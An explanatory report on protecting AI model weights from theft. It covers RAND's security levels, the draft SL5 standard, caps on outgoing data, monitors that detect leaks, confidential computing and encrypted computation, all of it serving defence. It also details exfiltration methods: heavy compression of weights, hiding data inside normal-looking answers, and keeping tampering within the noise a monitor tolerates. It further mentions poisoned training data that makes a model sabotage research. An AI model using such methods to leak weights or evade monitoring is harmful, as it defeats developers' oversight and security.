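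SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice that any competent technology company would recognise, though a company has to apply it everywhere. From SL3 upwards, the developer assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or knowledge of a flaw that nobody else has found. At SL4, the developer builds the most important protections into hardware rather than relying on software, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical system.

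RAND used the feasibility scores to help assign each measure to a security level. A defence against a particular route first appears at the level that corresponds to the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 on it. Eight routes scored 1 for the three lower classes and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a system built only to SL3 doesn't need specific defences against them.

But a score of 1 may cover any chance below 20%, as the example of the software flaw suggests. An OC3 attacker might then have a 5% chance with each of the eight routes. If these chances were independent, the attacker would have about a 34% chance of making progress through at least one. That progress might fall short of theft, and most criminals would look for something easier. Still, SL3 leaves some risk even from the attackers it is meant to stop, and RAND says only that it "can likely thwart" them.

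OC4 and OC5 operations differ mainly in priority. The same governments can run both, and the most capable can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, so spending $1 billion on one operation that year would have taken more than a quarter of that amount. A state can afford very few operations of that size. Whether SL4 is enough therefore depends on how badly a capable state wants a particular model, and a state might give higher priority to a model that could speed up a weapons programme.

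The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others said such a limit was unnecessary or unworkable. Given this disagreement, the SL4 and SL5 lists are best taken as reasonable proposals, since a company could carry out every item on them and still not know whether it was safe.

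### Does any level need a breakthrough?

In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable. Much of the equipment still had to be developed, but the researchers avoided measures that would need novel research or might prove infeasible. On this view, SL5 needs years of engineering and probably government help, but no scientific discovery. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that SL5 facilities for running trained models can be built now if their users accept tight operating limits. A draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) builds on the same levels.

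Reaching SL3 clearly requires no breakthrough. The 2024 list for SL3 is short and leaves much to the company's security team, so two companies could both claim to follow it yet have quite different protection. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, turns the list into 262 specific controls, adapted from NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53. Security specialists already know the catalogue, which should make it easier for an outside auditor to check a company's claim.

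The 262 controls address 31 routes that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals or insiders. RAND designed the controls so that a company could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. This is an estimate for a typical programme of work. If a company is hiring quickly and opening new data centres, its systems may change before it has finished securing them.

In May 2024, RAND listed seven security priorities for AI companies, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and running a programme against insider threats. It said that none was widely implemented but that all were feasible within a year. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.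 Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, the delay at this level is due more to cost, inconvenience and competing priorities than to missing technology.

SL3 matters a great deal for weapons misuse because OC3 includes well-resourced terrorist organisations and criminals who might sell what they stole. States that can mount an OC4 operation would usually gain less from the model's advice, but if a state stole the weights, others could still obtain them. The stolen copy would be only as secure as the state's own systems, and even American intelligence agencies have lost hacking tools they meant to keep secret.

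### Know-how that fits in a conversation

Even perfect security for the weights would not protect a developer's methods. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power as a rival with current ones.

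A developer can keep the weights on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers. An insight is harder to contain because it may exist in code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most important insights can be explained in two minutes, so limits on how much data can leave a building don't protect them. The experts consulted for the report said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

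Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain an insight, most of them taken from the 2024 report. Six are specific to insights, including former employees and people who draw information out of researchers in conversation. The experts thought several of the 44 were feasible even for amateurs, mainly because these routes rely on mistakes by the defender. The scores mean something different from those in 2024. Each expert said only whether a route was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore shows that the experts agreed an attack was possible, not that it was likely to succeed.

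The main defence is to divide the knowledge, so that nobody who leaves, talks or takes a bribe can give away all of it. At the lower levels, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. At the highest level, the company would confine work on its most sensitive insights to approved sites, restrict researchers' travel and perhaps house them there. It would also forbid anyone to work in more than one of the most secret areas. These rules would greatly hinder research in a field where progress often comes from combining ideas, and experts who saw the need for strong security generally accepted that the burden would be heavy.

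For weapons misuse, stolen weights are usually a more urgent danger than stolen training methods. Anyone with suitable chips can run the weights at once, but a training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to train a model, so a terrorist group would gain little from it. One exception is the cheap techniques that developers apply after training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these could let a small team, or even one person, make a publicly available model more capable.

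A state with its own data centres may value stolen training methods more than stolen weights. The weights give it one model, which will be out of date within a year or two, while a better training method improves every model it trains afterwards. The report gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models matched leading American ones on several tests with roughly a tenth of the computing power, at least partly because of algorithmic innovations. That figure leaves out the research before the final training run, and DeepSeek is not a case of theft, but the example suggests how much a state short of chips might gain by stealing better methods.

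Guarding insights mostly just delays their spread, because other researchers may discover the same technique independently. Once they do, the secret is worthless, however well the company kept it. Securing the weights also helps protect insights, since an expert can work out some of a developer's methods by studying its weights.

### Leaks, convictions and thefts so far

The 2024 report counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA, in March 2023. Meta had offered the weights to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, in January 2024, which its chief executive said had been leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required a break-in, because both companies had already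 given the weights to outsiders.

An insider has also stolen AI secrets from a company with far stronger security than most. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. The documents did not include a model's weights, but the case supports the experts' view that insiders are among the greatest risks, since Ding did not have to get past the defences against outsiders.

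No outsider broke in and took a leading model's weights in any of these cases. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, which covers the Financial Times report on the two companies, Gupta describes such a theft as possible but mentions no actual case.

A lack of public cases would be only weak evidence that no state has stolen a model, because states would have strong reasons to keep such a theft secret. RAND notes that most of the advanced groups that break into networks go undiscovered for years. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that a state had already stolen a leading model, and that such a theft would have had only a 20% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no theft should then lower their estimate only to about 17%.

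An absence of reported thefts would be somewhat better evidence that criminals had not stolen a leading model. A gang that had stolen one would probably try to sell it, demand a ransom or publish it, and any of these would make the theft much harder to hide.

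## Isolating the weights and limiting what can leave

A thief who reaches a model's weights still has to get a very large file out of the data centre. If every outbound connection is slow enough, sending a complete copy will take months or years, even if nobody notices the theft. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026) includes many other protections for the weights but relies on this limit if those fail.

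### The draft standard's design

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort, wrote the draft with help from security specialists at AI companies and data-centre operators and from former government officials. The draft assumes an attacker in RAND's top class, OC5, with 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore focuses on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and specially designed chips.

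The company's most sensitive work takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It may join several sites, including offices. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

This network contains weight enclaves, isolated areas that are the only places where programs may use unencrypted weights. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may directly connect two of them. Only code that the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed can run there, so a researcher cannot run a new, untested program on the weights. If a model writes its own research experiments, they run in a confined environment outside the enclave.

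The rooms follow US government rules for handling intelligence secrets. They have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and no wireless devices. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the rooms need shielding. Racks inside an enclave need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and the most sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval, so a bribed engineer could no longer act alone.

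A state with $1 billion might still find a flaw in the signed code or recruit both people. The final barrier is a hardware cap on how much data can leave each enclave, which an intruder who controls the software can't raise.

### Why a cap on outgoing data matters

The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the connection speed. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Sending it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. A thief can shorten both times by compressing the file first.

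| Speed of the connection | No compression | 16-fold compression | 160-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 3.2 years | 116 days |

Unlike most security measures, a cap on how fast data can leave the enclave doesn't depend on recognising an attack or on having no unknown flaws. However clever the attack, a thief can't send data faster than the connection allows. The cap also gives the enclave's defenders more time to notice something wrong.

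The cap applies only to the connection, though. It doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the door, so it also depends on the security of the building. The draft lets a company that needs to move more data than the cap permits, such as a whole model, send it on encrypted physical media. This exception is sensible, but it gives attackers a legitimate shipment to target, and the shipment's safety depends on the encryption keys and the people who carry it.

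How slow the connection needs to be depends on how long the weights stay worth stealing. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a theft lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer valuable. This applies to a commercial rival, who wants the best model available, but much less to someone who wants help with a weapon, because a model that can give such help can still give it after a better one comes out. A company that sets its bandwidth cap by the commercial life of its models may therefore set it too high to guard against weapons misuse.

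The draft leaves each company to choose a speed based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. It warns that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs to send.

### How far a thief could compress the weights

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, often by a factor of two to four. They can't easily go much further, because the compressed models have to work well without repair. A thief can compress a model further, accept a damaged copy, and spend time and computing power repairing it later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much more compression this allows in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

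Brown and colleagues' clearest result is for Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, then repaired it with further training on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in its original training. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Random weights given the same further training scored no better than chance, so the compressed file must have preserved most of the model's knowledge. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

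The evidence for larger models is weaker. Brown and colleagues found that larger models could often be compressed with less error in the individual weights, and suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked. When they compressed a model with 7 billion weights about tenfold, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. They had given it only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model, so a thief who trained it for longer would probably get a better result.

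Nobody has shown that a thief could compress a leading model 16-fold with little loss. A company should still plan for at least that much compression, because it has to choose its buildings and network connections years ahead, and a thief can use any compression method that exists at the time of the theft.

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences. The first, further training to make the weights harder to compress, increased the compressed file size by only 3% to 10%. That would add at most about a day to the 11.6-day theft in the table.

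In the second defence, the developer keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo the rearrangement, and they restored one layer of a model using few resources. Restoring a whole model at once seemed much harder, so the defence might delay an attacker, but a company shouldn't depend on it.

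They think the third, a forensic watermark, is the most promising. The developer hides a short message in the weights that records which server held the copy and when. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the message survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. That is only about a thousandth of the training they used to repair their compressed model, and they did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. A watermark also helps only after the theft, and only if the developer can examine the stolen copy. It might identify a leak that somebody posted online, but it would not expose a state that kept the model to itself.

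### The conflict with serving customers

A cap of 1 megabit per second allows about 10.8 gigabytes a day. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, a company could serve about 360,000 people under the cap if their requests were spread evenly over the day. A service with 100 million daily users would send out 3 terabytes of ordinary text a day, which is more than the size of the 2-terabyte model.

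An intruder couldn't replace all that text with weights, because customers would notice. But an intruder who controlled the server could hide data in answers that look normal. Brown and colleagues estimated how long this would take for a model of 1.8 trillion weights. They assumed that the attacker controls 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. The time depends heavily on what the service produces:

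| What each user receives in a day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues calculated these times from their formula and estimates. They say that compression can cut the time a theft takes from months to days, but that applies to a service that sends images. For a service that sends only text, compression cuts the time from many years to about six months. They also assumed extreme compression. A similar level lowered the small model's score from 56.5% to 48.4%.

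They also assumed a 0.1% chance each day that the company detects the theft. The thief would then have about an 83% chance of finishing the 188-day theft unnoticed. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, this would fall to about 15%. Slowing a theft is therefore most useful when the company is also good at detecting it.

Judging by the table, a fairly easy improvement would be Brown and colleagues' proposal to keep the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images, speech and video. Only text would leave the machines that hold the weights, and the other systems would turn it into media.

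The draft standard mostly avoids the conflict because its main use case is a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research, with no public service on the protected network. Even then, the company has to limit how much data leaves the enclave. The draft suggests removing a model's written reasoning from answers before they leave, sending summaries instead of raw results, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. In *Security* (2025), a talk she gave as co-lead of the Task Force, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at all under SL5.

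### Making the answers smaller

The developer can also use compression. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used language models to compress text to about a tenth of its size as a list of tokens, without losing a word. The sender and receiver both have a small model that predicts the text, so the sender transmits only the information the model fails to predict. When they had a model rewrite its answers more briefly first, they reached about 3%.

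If the service with 100 million users compressed its text to a tenth of its size, the outgoing data would take almost a week, rather than 16 hours, to add up to one copy of the model. A thief who compressed the weights 16-fold would cut that to about 10 hours. Compressing the answers therefore roughly offsets compression of the weights, but leaves the defender no better off than if neither side had compressed anything.

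Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much more drastic method, in which a small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and then asks a much stronger model, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Haiku uses the answers to revise its solution. Only the answers have to leave the protected machine, so each exchange sends out just 10 bits. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% in the easier problem sets and 7% to 38% in the harder ones.

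Most of this improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. Haiku solved 19.1% of one set of school mathematics problems when it answered its own questions, and 23.3% when Opus answered them. On a set of very hard questions from many fields, the figures were 6.5% and 7.9%, and on competition mathematics Haiku did better without Opus. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. Opus also had the correct solutions in front of it when it answered, which it wouldn't have in real use. The experiment shows that 10 bits can carry a useful correction, but not that they can replace a strong model's full answer.

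Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the most capable model send only such answers, while a weaker model outside writes the text that customers read. This would protect the strongest model well, but they note that it helps only if losing the weaker model would be much less dangerous, which may not be the case for weapons. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1, which approved customers can use, as having reached the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

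### Checking that the model wrote the answers

A company can also make it harder to hide data in the answers it does send. Language models choose each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a number called a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, a model should produce almost exactly the same text. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues (2025) use this to detect theft. The company records every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted computer recalculates a random sample of the answers. Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the computer can check all the tokens at once instead of writing them one by one.

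However, two runs sometimes produce different outputs even without tampering. Chips round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which can change with how busy the machine is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. An intruder can hide data in these choices because the changes look like ordinary noise.

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information that could pass their check unnoticed. For a model with 30 billion weights, it was less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could leak. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service with about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. This is a worst-case limit, so a real thief would probably be slower. But the calculation assumes that the weights can't be compressed. Compressing them 16-fold would cut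 200 days to 12.5.

The limit also requires that the thief has no other way to get the weights out, that the checking computer and the records are secure, and that nobody can predict which answers the company will check. A state that could break into the main servers might also attack the checking computer and the records, but these should be easier to defend because they don't have to respond to customers.

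The paper gives inconsistent rates of false alarms, less than 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the main text. If these are rates per token and the errors are independent, a 500-token answer would raise a false alarm more than 99% of the time at a rate of 1% and about 5% of the time at 0.01%. Even 5% is far too high for a service that produces millions of answers a day, unless the company has a good way to combine the evidence. Rinberg and colleagues left the choice of method to each company.

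Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule under which the company raises the alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classes as dangerous. In simulated runs of 250 answers, this rule raised false alarms on at least 98% of the honest runs and missed every theft by an intruder who did not know the seed.

Their own monitor accumulates evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies the score by

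1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious change and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. On honest traffic the average multiplier is at most 1, so the chance of reaching 200 is at most one in 200, no matter how long the monitor runs. Allowing for a possible error in q, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for what counts as suspicious.

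In tests on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, this monitor detected every simulated theft by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed can choose the changes more carefully and leak the weights more slowly. The monitor detected the faster of these thefts on two of the models, but hardly any on the other two, where untampered runs differ more often.

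One of the simulated thefts that the monitor missed leaked 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take about 530 trillion tokens, or 33 trillion with 16-fold compression. A service that wrote a trillion tokens a day would lose the compressed model in about a month if every answer carried hidden data. The simulations stopped after 250 answers, and a real theft would need billions, so a monitor might still catch it. But if the changes stayed within the range that the monitor accepts as noise, the thief's answers would look no more suspicious than honest ones, and checking more of them wouldn't help.

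Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can limit leaks by this route but can't eliminate them, and that small secrets can still get out. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take roughly 8,500 tokens at the same rate, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. The 1% guarantee holds only while the model, software and kinds of prompts stay the same as when the company calibrated the monitor. A company that changes these every few weeks would have to recalibrate each time.

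### What the standard leaves open

Choosing the cap is an engineering problem that doesn't require a scientific discovery. A company can measure how much data its researchers need to send out and how much it can shrink that data, though the resulting cap may be inconvenient.

The Task Force is unsure whether long-distance links between sites can withstand an attack by a state, even with two encryption devices in a row. Companies can buy devices certified to a public US standard, while the government and its contractors can use stronger ones. Solving this problem too depends mainly on engineering, testing and access to government equipment, but only people who know the best attackers' capabilities can judge whether the links are secure enough.

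Training one model at several sites while capping the data that can leave each site is a research problem. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and an ordinary update covers every weight, so it is about as large as the model. A cap that stops a thief from sending the model out also stops a company from sending these updates. The draft speculates that sites could instead train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media, but researchers would have to find out how well a model learns that way. Without a workable method, companies would have to fit each training run into a single building.

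Screening incoming data also needs research, and here the draft explicitly calls for breakthroughs. A model learns from large amounts of outside text and code, and an attacker could plant material in it that makes the model sabotage research or help with a theft. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until it has passed automated screening, with people reviewing anything flagged, but says current methods won't stop a sophisticated attacker. This weakness is less serious for theft, because the cap applies to a corrupted model just as it does to a human intruder, but the cap doesn't prevent sabotage inside the enclave.

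Vetting staff is a legal and political problem. A private company can interview applicants and check the records it can access, but it lacks a government's powers and intelligence files, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how it monitors its employees. The draft suggests that companies may need government help. Thiergart argues that the usual US clearance process is too slow for the industry, that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, suggests changing the law to allow deeper screening, for which there is a precedent in nuclear regulation.

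Even the parts that need only engineering will take years. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before they manufacture it, and Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states. He proposes small pilot sites first, which would run finished models but not train them, and then government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, warns that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research. The draft was meant to protect systems used for that purpose.

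## Keeping weights encrypted while they are in use

Even in a well-isolated enclave, an intruder who takes control of the machine running a model may be able to read its weights. Ordinary encryption protects them only in storage and in transit, because a chip can't do useful arithmetic on encrypted numbers. For example, multiplying a weight of 0.37 by 2 should give 0.74, but encryption turns 0.37 into an unrelated string of digits, and doubling that string gives a result that decrypts to nonsense.

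The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and in a busy service they are readable nearly all the time. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that a service loads the weights into the chips' memory when it starts and leaves them there for as long as it runs. The developer often rents those chips, so the people who own and repair the machines may not be its employees.

### From a locked file to a running model

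Confidential computing tries to confine the readable weights to the inside of the hardware, where even the machine's operator can't get at them. In outline, it works like this:

1. In the factory, the chip maker puts a secret signing key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. This is the chip's root of trust, and the secret key is never supposed to leave the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
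3. A key server run by the developer sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint and sends back the result.
4. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on its list of approved software. This proof of which code is running is called attestation.
5. If both checks succeed, the key server releases the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this chip can open it.
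6. The encrypted weights pass through the host, the ordinary computer that the AI chip is plugged into. The chip decrypts them internally, runs the model, and encrypts the answers before they leave.

The signed report in step 3 can be written as

r = Sign(s, n ∥ H(c))

where s is the chip's secret key, n is the random number, c is the code, H(c) is its fingerprint, and ∥ means joining the two together. Without n, an intruder could record a report while the machine was running approved code, then replay it after replacing the code.

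Attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is safe. If an approved program has a flaw, the chip will still correctly report that the program is running, and the key server will release the key. The key server also becomes a target, because someone who controls it or can add software to its approved list can get the key without attacking the chip.

Commercial products can already do most of what is needed to keep weights encrypted while they are in use, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it. The leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance among the areas of AI security they considered. Jain and colleagues say that it adds 10% to 20% in delay and that most services run without it. If each chip took that much longer over every job, a company would need 10% to 20% more chips to serve the same customers, which would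 be technically feasible but expensive for a large developer.

### What current chips leave exposed

The SL5 Task Force wants more than these products provide. According to its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an AI chip should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, taps the connections between chips, or attacks the hardware physically.

On Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area of the host's main processor. An attacker who breaks into that area may be able to undermine the AI chip's protection without breaking into the chip itself.

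Commercial products also aren't designed to withstand physical attack. In 2025, academic researchers defeated the secure hardware in Intel and AMD processors using physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. Both companies replied that the products were not meant to stop such attacks. That is reasonable for customers who mainly worry about hackers on the internet and trust the data centre's guards, but it is inadequate for weights that a state wants, because a state can bribe a technician. Until the chips improve, data centres have to rely on locked rooms and the two-person rule to protect against physical attack.

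The memory of the AI chip is another weak point. Jain and colleagues note that Nvidia's confidential computing controls who may read this memory but leaves the weights in it unencrypted, so someone who probed the hardware directly could recover them. They think encrypting it would slow the chip too much. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights that uses all of them for every token has to read 140 gigabytes at each step, or 7 terabytes a second at 50 steps a second. Main processors encrypt their memory, but they move data far more slowly. The draft standard calls for physical tamper protection around the chip's memory and computing cores, but leaves the data inside unencrypted.

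The Task Force's remaining concern is the composition attack, in which an intruder combines operations that were each approved separately. A model needs some operations that copy numbers between parts of memory and others that send results out, and an intruder might be able to use them together to send out the weights. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this.

The draft mentions two promising remedies. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the host's processor from the parts that have to be trusted. The AI chip controls access to its own memory and checks each task as well as the sequence of tasks. The second is to merge the many small programs that run on the chip into a few larger ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. A developer could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but would have to repeat much of the checking whenever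 its engineers changed how the model runs.

Keeping weights encrypted in use is harder for a leading model because it is spread over many chips. Jain and colleagues warn that a single machine without the protection compromises the security of the whole system. An attacker who extracts the signing key from one genuine chip might also be able to impersonate it and request the weights. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting only chips it has registered and can account for, which is easier in its own building than in a rented one.

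### Scrambling the layout of memory

Software that runs models usually stores the weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order for speed. This arrangement also makes a raw copy of the memory easy to interpret. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which an observer reconstructed a neural network exactly by watching the traffic between the host and the chip.

Their system, CloakLM, makes such a copy harder to use. It limits how much data an attacker can extract through the connection to the host, shuffles the order in which layers and parts of layers are stored, and scatters the pieces across the chip's physical memory. The authorised program keeps a map of where everything is, which a thief who copies the raw memory does not get.

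CloakLM is a working prototype that needs no new hardware. The researchers tested it with Llama and Qwen models spread over several chips and describe its performance as near-native, meaning the model runs almost as fast as it would without the protection. This low overhead makes it attractive for developers who can't get confidential computing on every machine they rent.

They describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Every scattered piece still contains readable weights. If each piece were 2 megabytes (a figure for illustration), a 140-gigabyte model would be split into about 70,000 pieces. A thief could not try every possible order but might not need to, because pieces from the same table of weights may resemble each other statistically. Brown and colleagues found a way to undo a related kind of rearrangement when they tested it as a defence against theft.

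CloakLM also depends on the host's operating system and the software serving the model being trustworthy. An attacker who takes over either can read the map, so the system is of little use against the kind of intruder SL5 is meant to stop. It should help most against another customer of the same cloud, or a technician with a device but no access to the software. Outside researchers should try to reassemble a scattered model before a leading company relies on CloakLM even against these attackers.

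### Sealed hardware for the weights

In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth in importance. The agenda describes it as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that would protect weights against theft or misuse, and lists it as still to be designed and built.

Small devices of this kind, called hardware security modules, have existed for decades. Banks keep their most important keys in these sealed units, which erase the keys if they detect someone opening them. The draft standard requires similar certified protection for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. A hardware security module can guard the key that decrypts a model's weights, but the chips still have to hold the weights in readable form, so a secure weight module would have to enclose the chips and their memory too.

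Nobody has publicly demonstrated a tamper-responding enclosure around the hardware that runs a leading model. A modern rack can hold 72 AI chips, uses as much electricity as dozens of homes, and needs liquid cooling, so pipes and cables must pass through the enclosure. A skilled attacker could try to get in beside any of them. The sensors must also detect a careful intrusion without mistaking pump vibration for one, because an alarm erases the keys and shuts down the service.

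Repairs are another problem. If each chip fails once in ten years on average, a rack of 72 will have a failure about every seven weeks. After each failure, the company would have to open the enclosure, inspect it, seal it again and release new keys. Every repair gives a bribed technician an opportunity. The designers could build in spare chips and leave the broken ones in place, which would cost more but keep the enclosure shut for longer.

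These look like engineering problems, and the module would not require a new scientific principle. It would be most valuable if only short questions and answers crossed the enclosure's boundary, with a hardware limit on outgoing data. An intruder who controlled the host would then find no readable weights on it.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for readable weights. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer that is correct once decrypted.

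A toy example shows the idea for addition. Someone can hide 3 and 5 by adding a secret number to each, say 1,000 and 2,000. A second person who sees only 1,003 and 2,005 can add them to get 3,008 without learning the original numbers, and whoever knows the secret numbers can subtract 3,000 to get 8. Real schemes are far more secure and also handle multiplication, but each operation adds a little error, called noise, to the encrypted result. Before the noise makes the answer unrecoverable, the computer has to run a slow procedure to reduce it. A language model needs enormous numbers of multiplications, along with functions that the computer can only approximate through more additions and multiplications.

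The method works for small models. THOR, a system presented in 2025, ran BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, on one short encrypted passage. This took about ten minutes on one data-centre chip, roughly 100,000 times as long as the few thousandths of a second the same chip would need for unencrypted text.

At that rate, a model that normally writes 50 tokens a second would take more than half an hour to produce each token, and about 12 days to write a 500-token answer. The slowdown might be smaller or larger for bigger models, and other systems may already be faster. But a company that could tolerate a tenfold slowdown would still need encrypted computation to become about 10,000 times faster.

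THOR also solves an easier problem than protecting weights. It is designed to hide the user's text from the company running the model, so it encrypts the text and leaves the weights readable. Encrypting the weights too would make each multiplication take more computation, because both numbers would be encrypted.

Someone also has to decrypt the model's answers, and in ordinary schemes the same key decrypts the weights. The company would still need one very secure machine to hold that key, although the machine could be small and simple. It would have to be well isolated, because a key is short enough to leak through a connection far too slow to leak the weights.

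Homomorphic encryption most clearly needs a breakthrough, of all the protections considered here, before a leading company could use it. Several groups are designing special chips for its arithmetic, which will help, but much of the improvement would probably have to come from better mathematics.

### Trusting the chip maker, and waiting for it

Attestation lets a developer rely less on the data centre but more on the companies that design and make the chips. Someone who copied the signing keys as the maker put them into chips could pass off an ordinary computer as genuine secure hardware and request the weights. Registering each chip on arrival would help the developer reject keys copied from chips that went elsewhere, but not keys copied from its own. A designer could also hide a flaw in the chip, which attestation wouldn't reveal because the chip would be genuine.

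Under the draft standard, companies would list their suppliers by how critical they are, keep checking them, and make subcontractors meet the same requirements. They would also inspect and test components for counterfeits and tampering. These precautions are sensible against substituted parts but much weaker against a change made in a chip's design, because a leading AI chip has more than 100 billion transistors and a thorough physical examination would destroy it.

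Using two suppliers is the usual protection against a flaw in one supplier's product, and the draft does this for network encryption. It would be difficult with AI chips because Nvidia has about 92% of the market, according to Jain and colleagues. Two different chips also wouldn't protect the weights the way two layers of encryption do, since a thief could steal the model from whichever chip was easier to attack.

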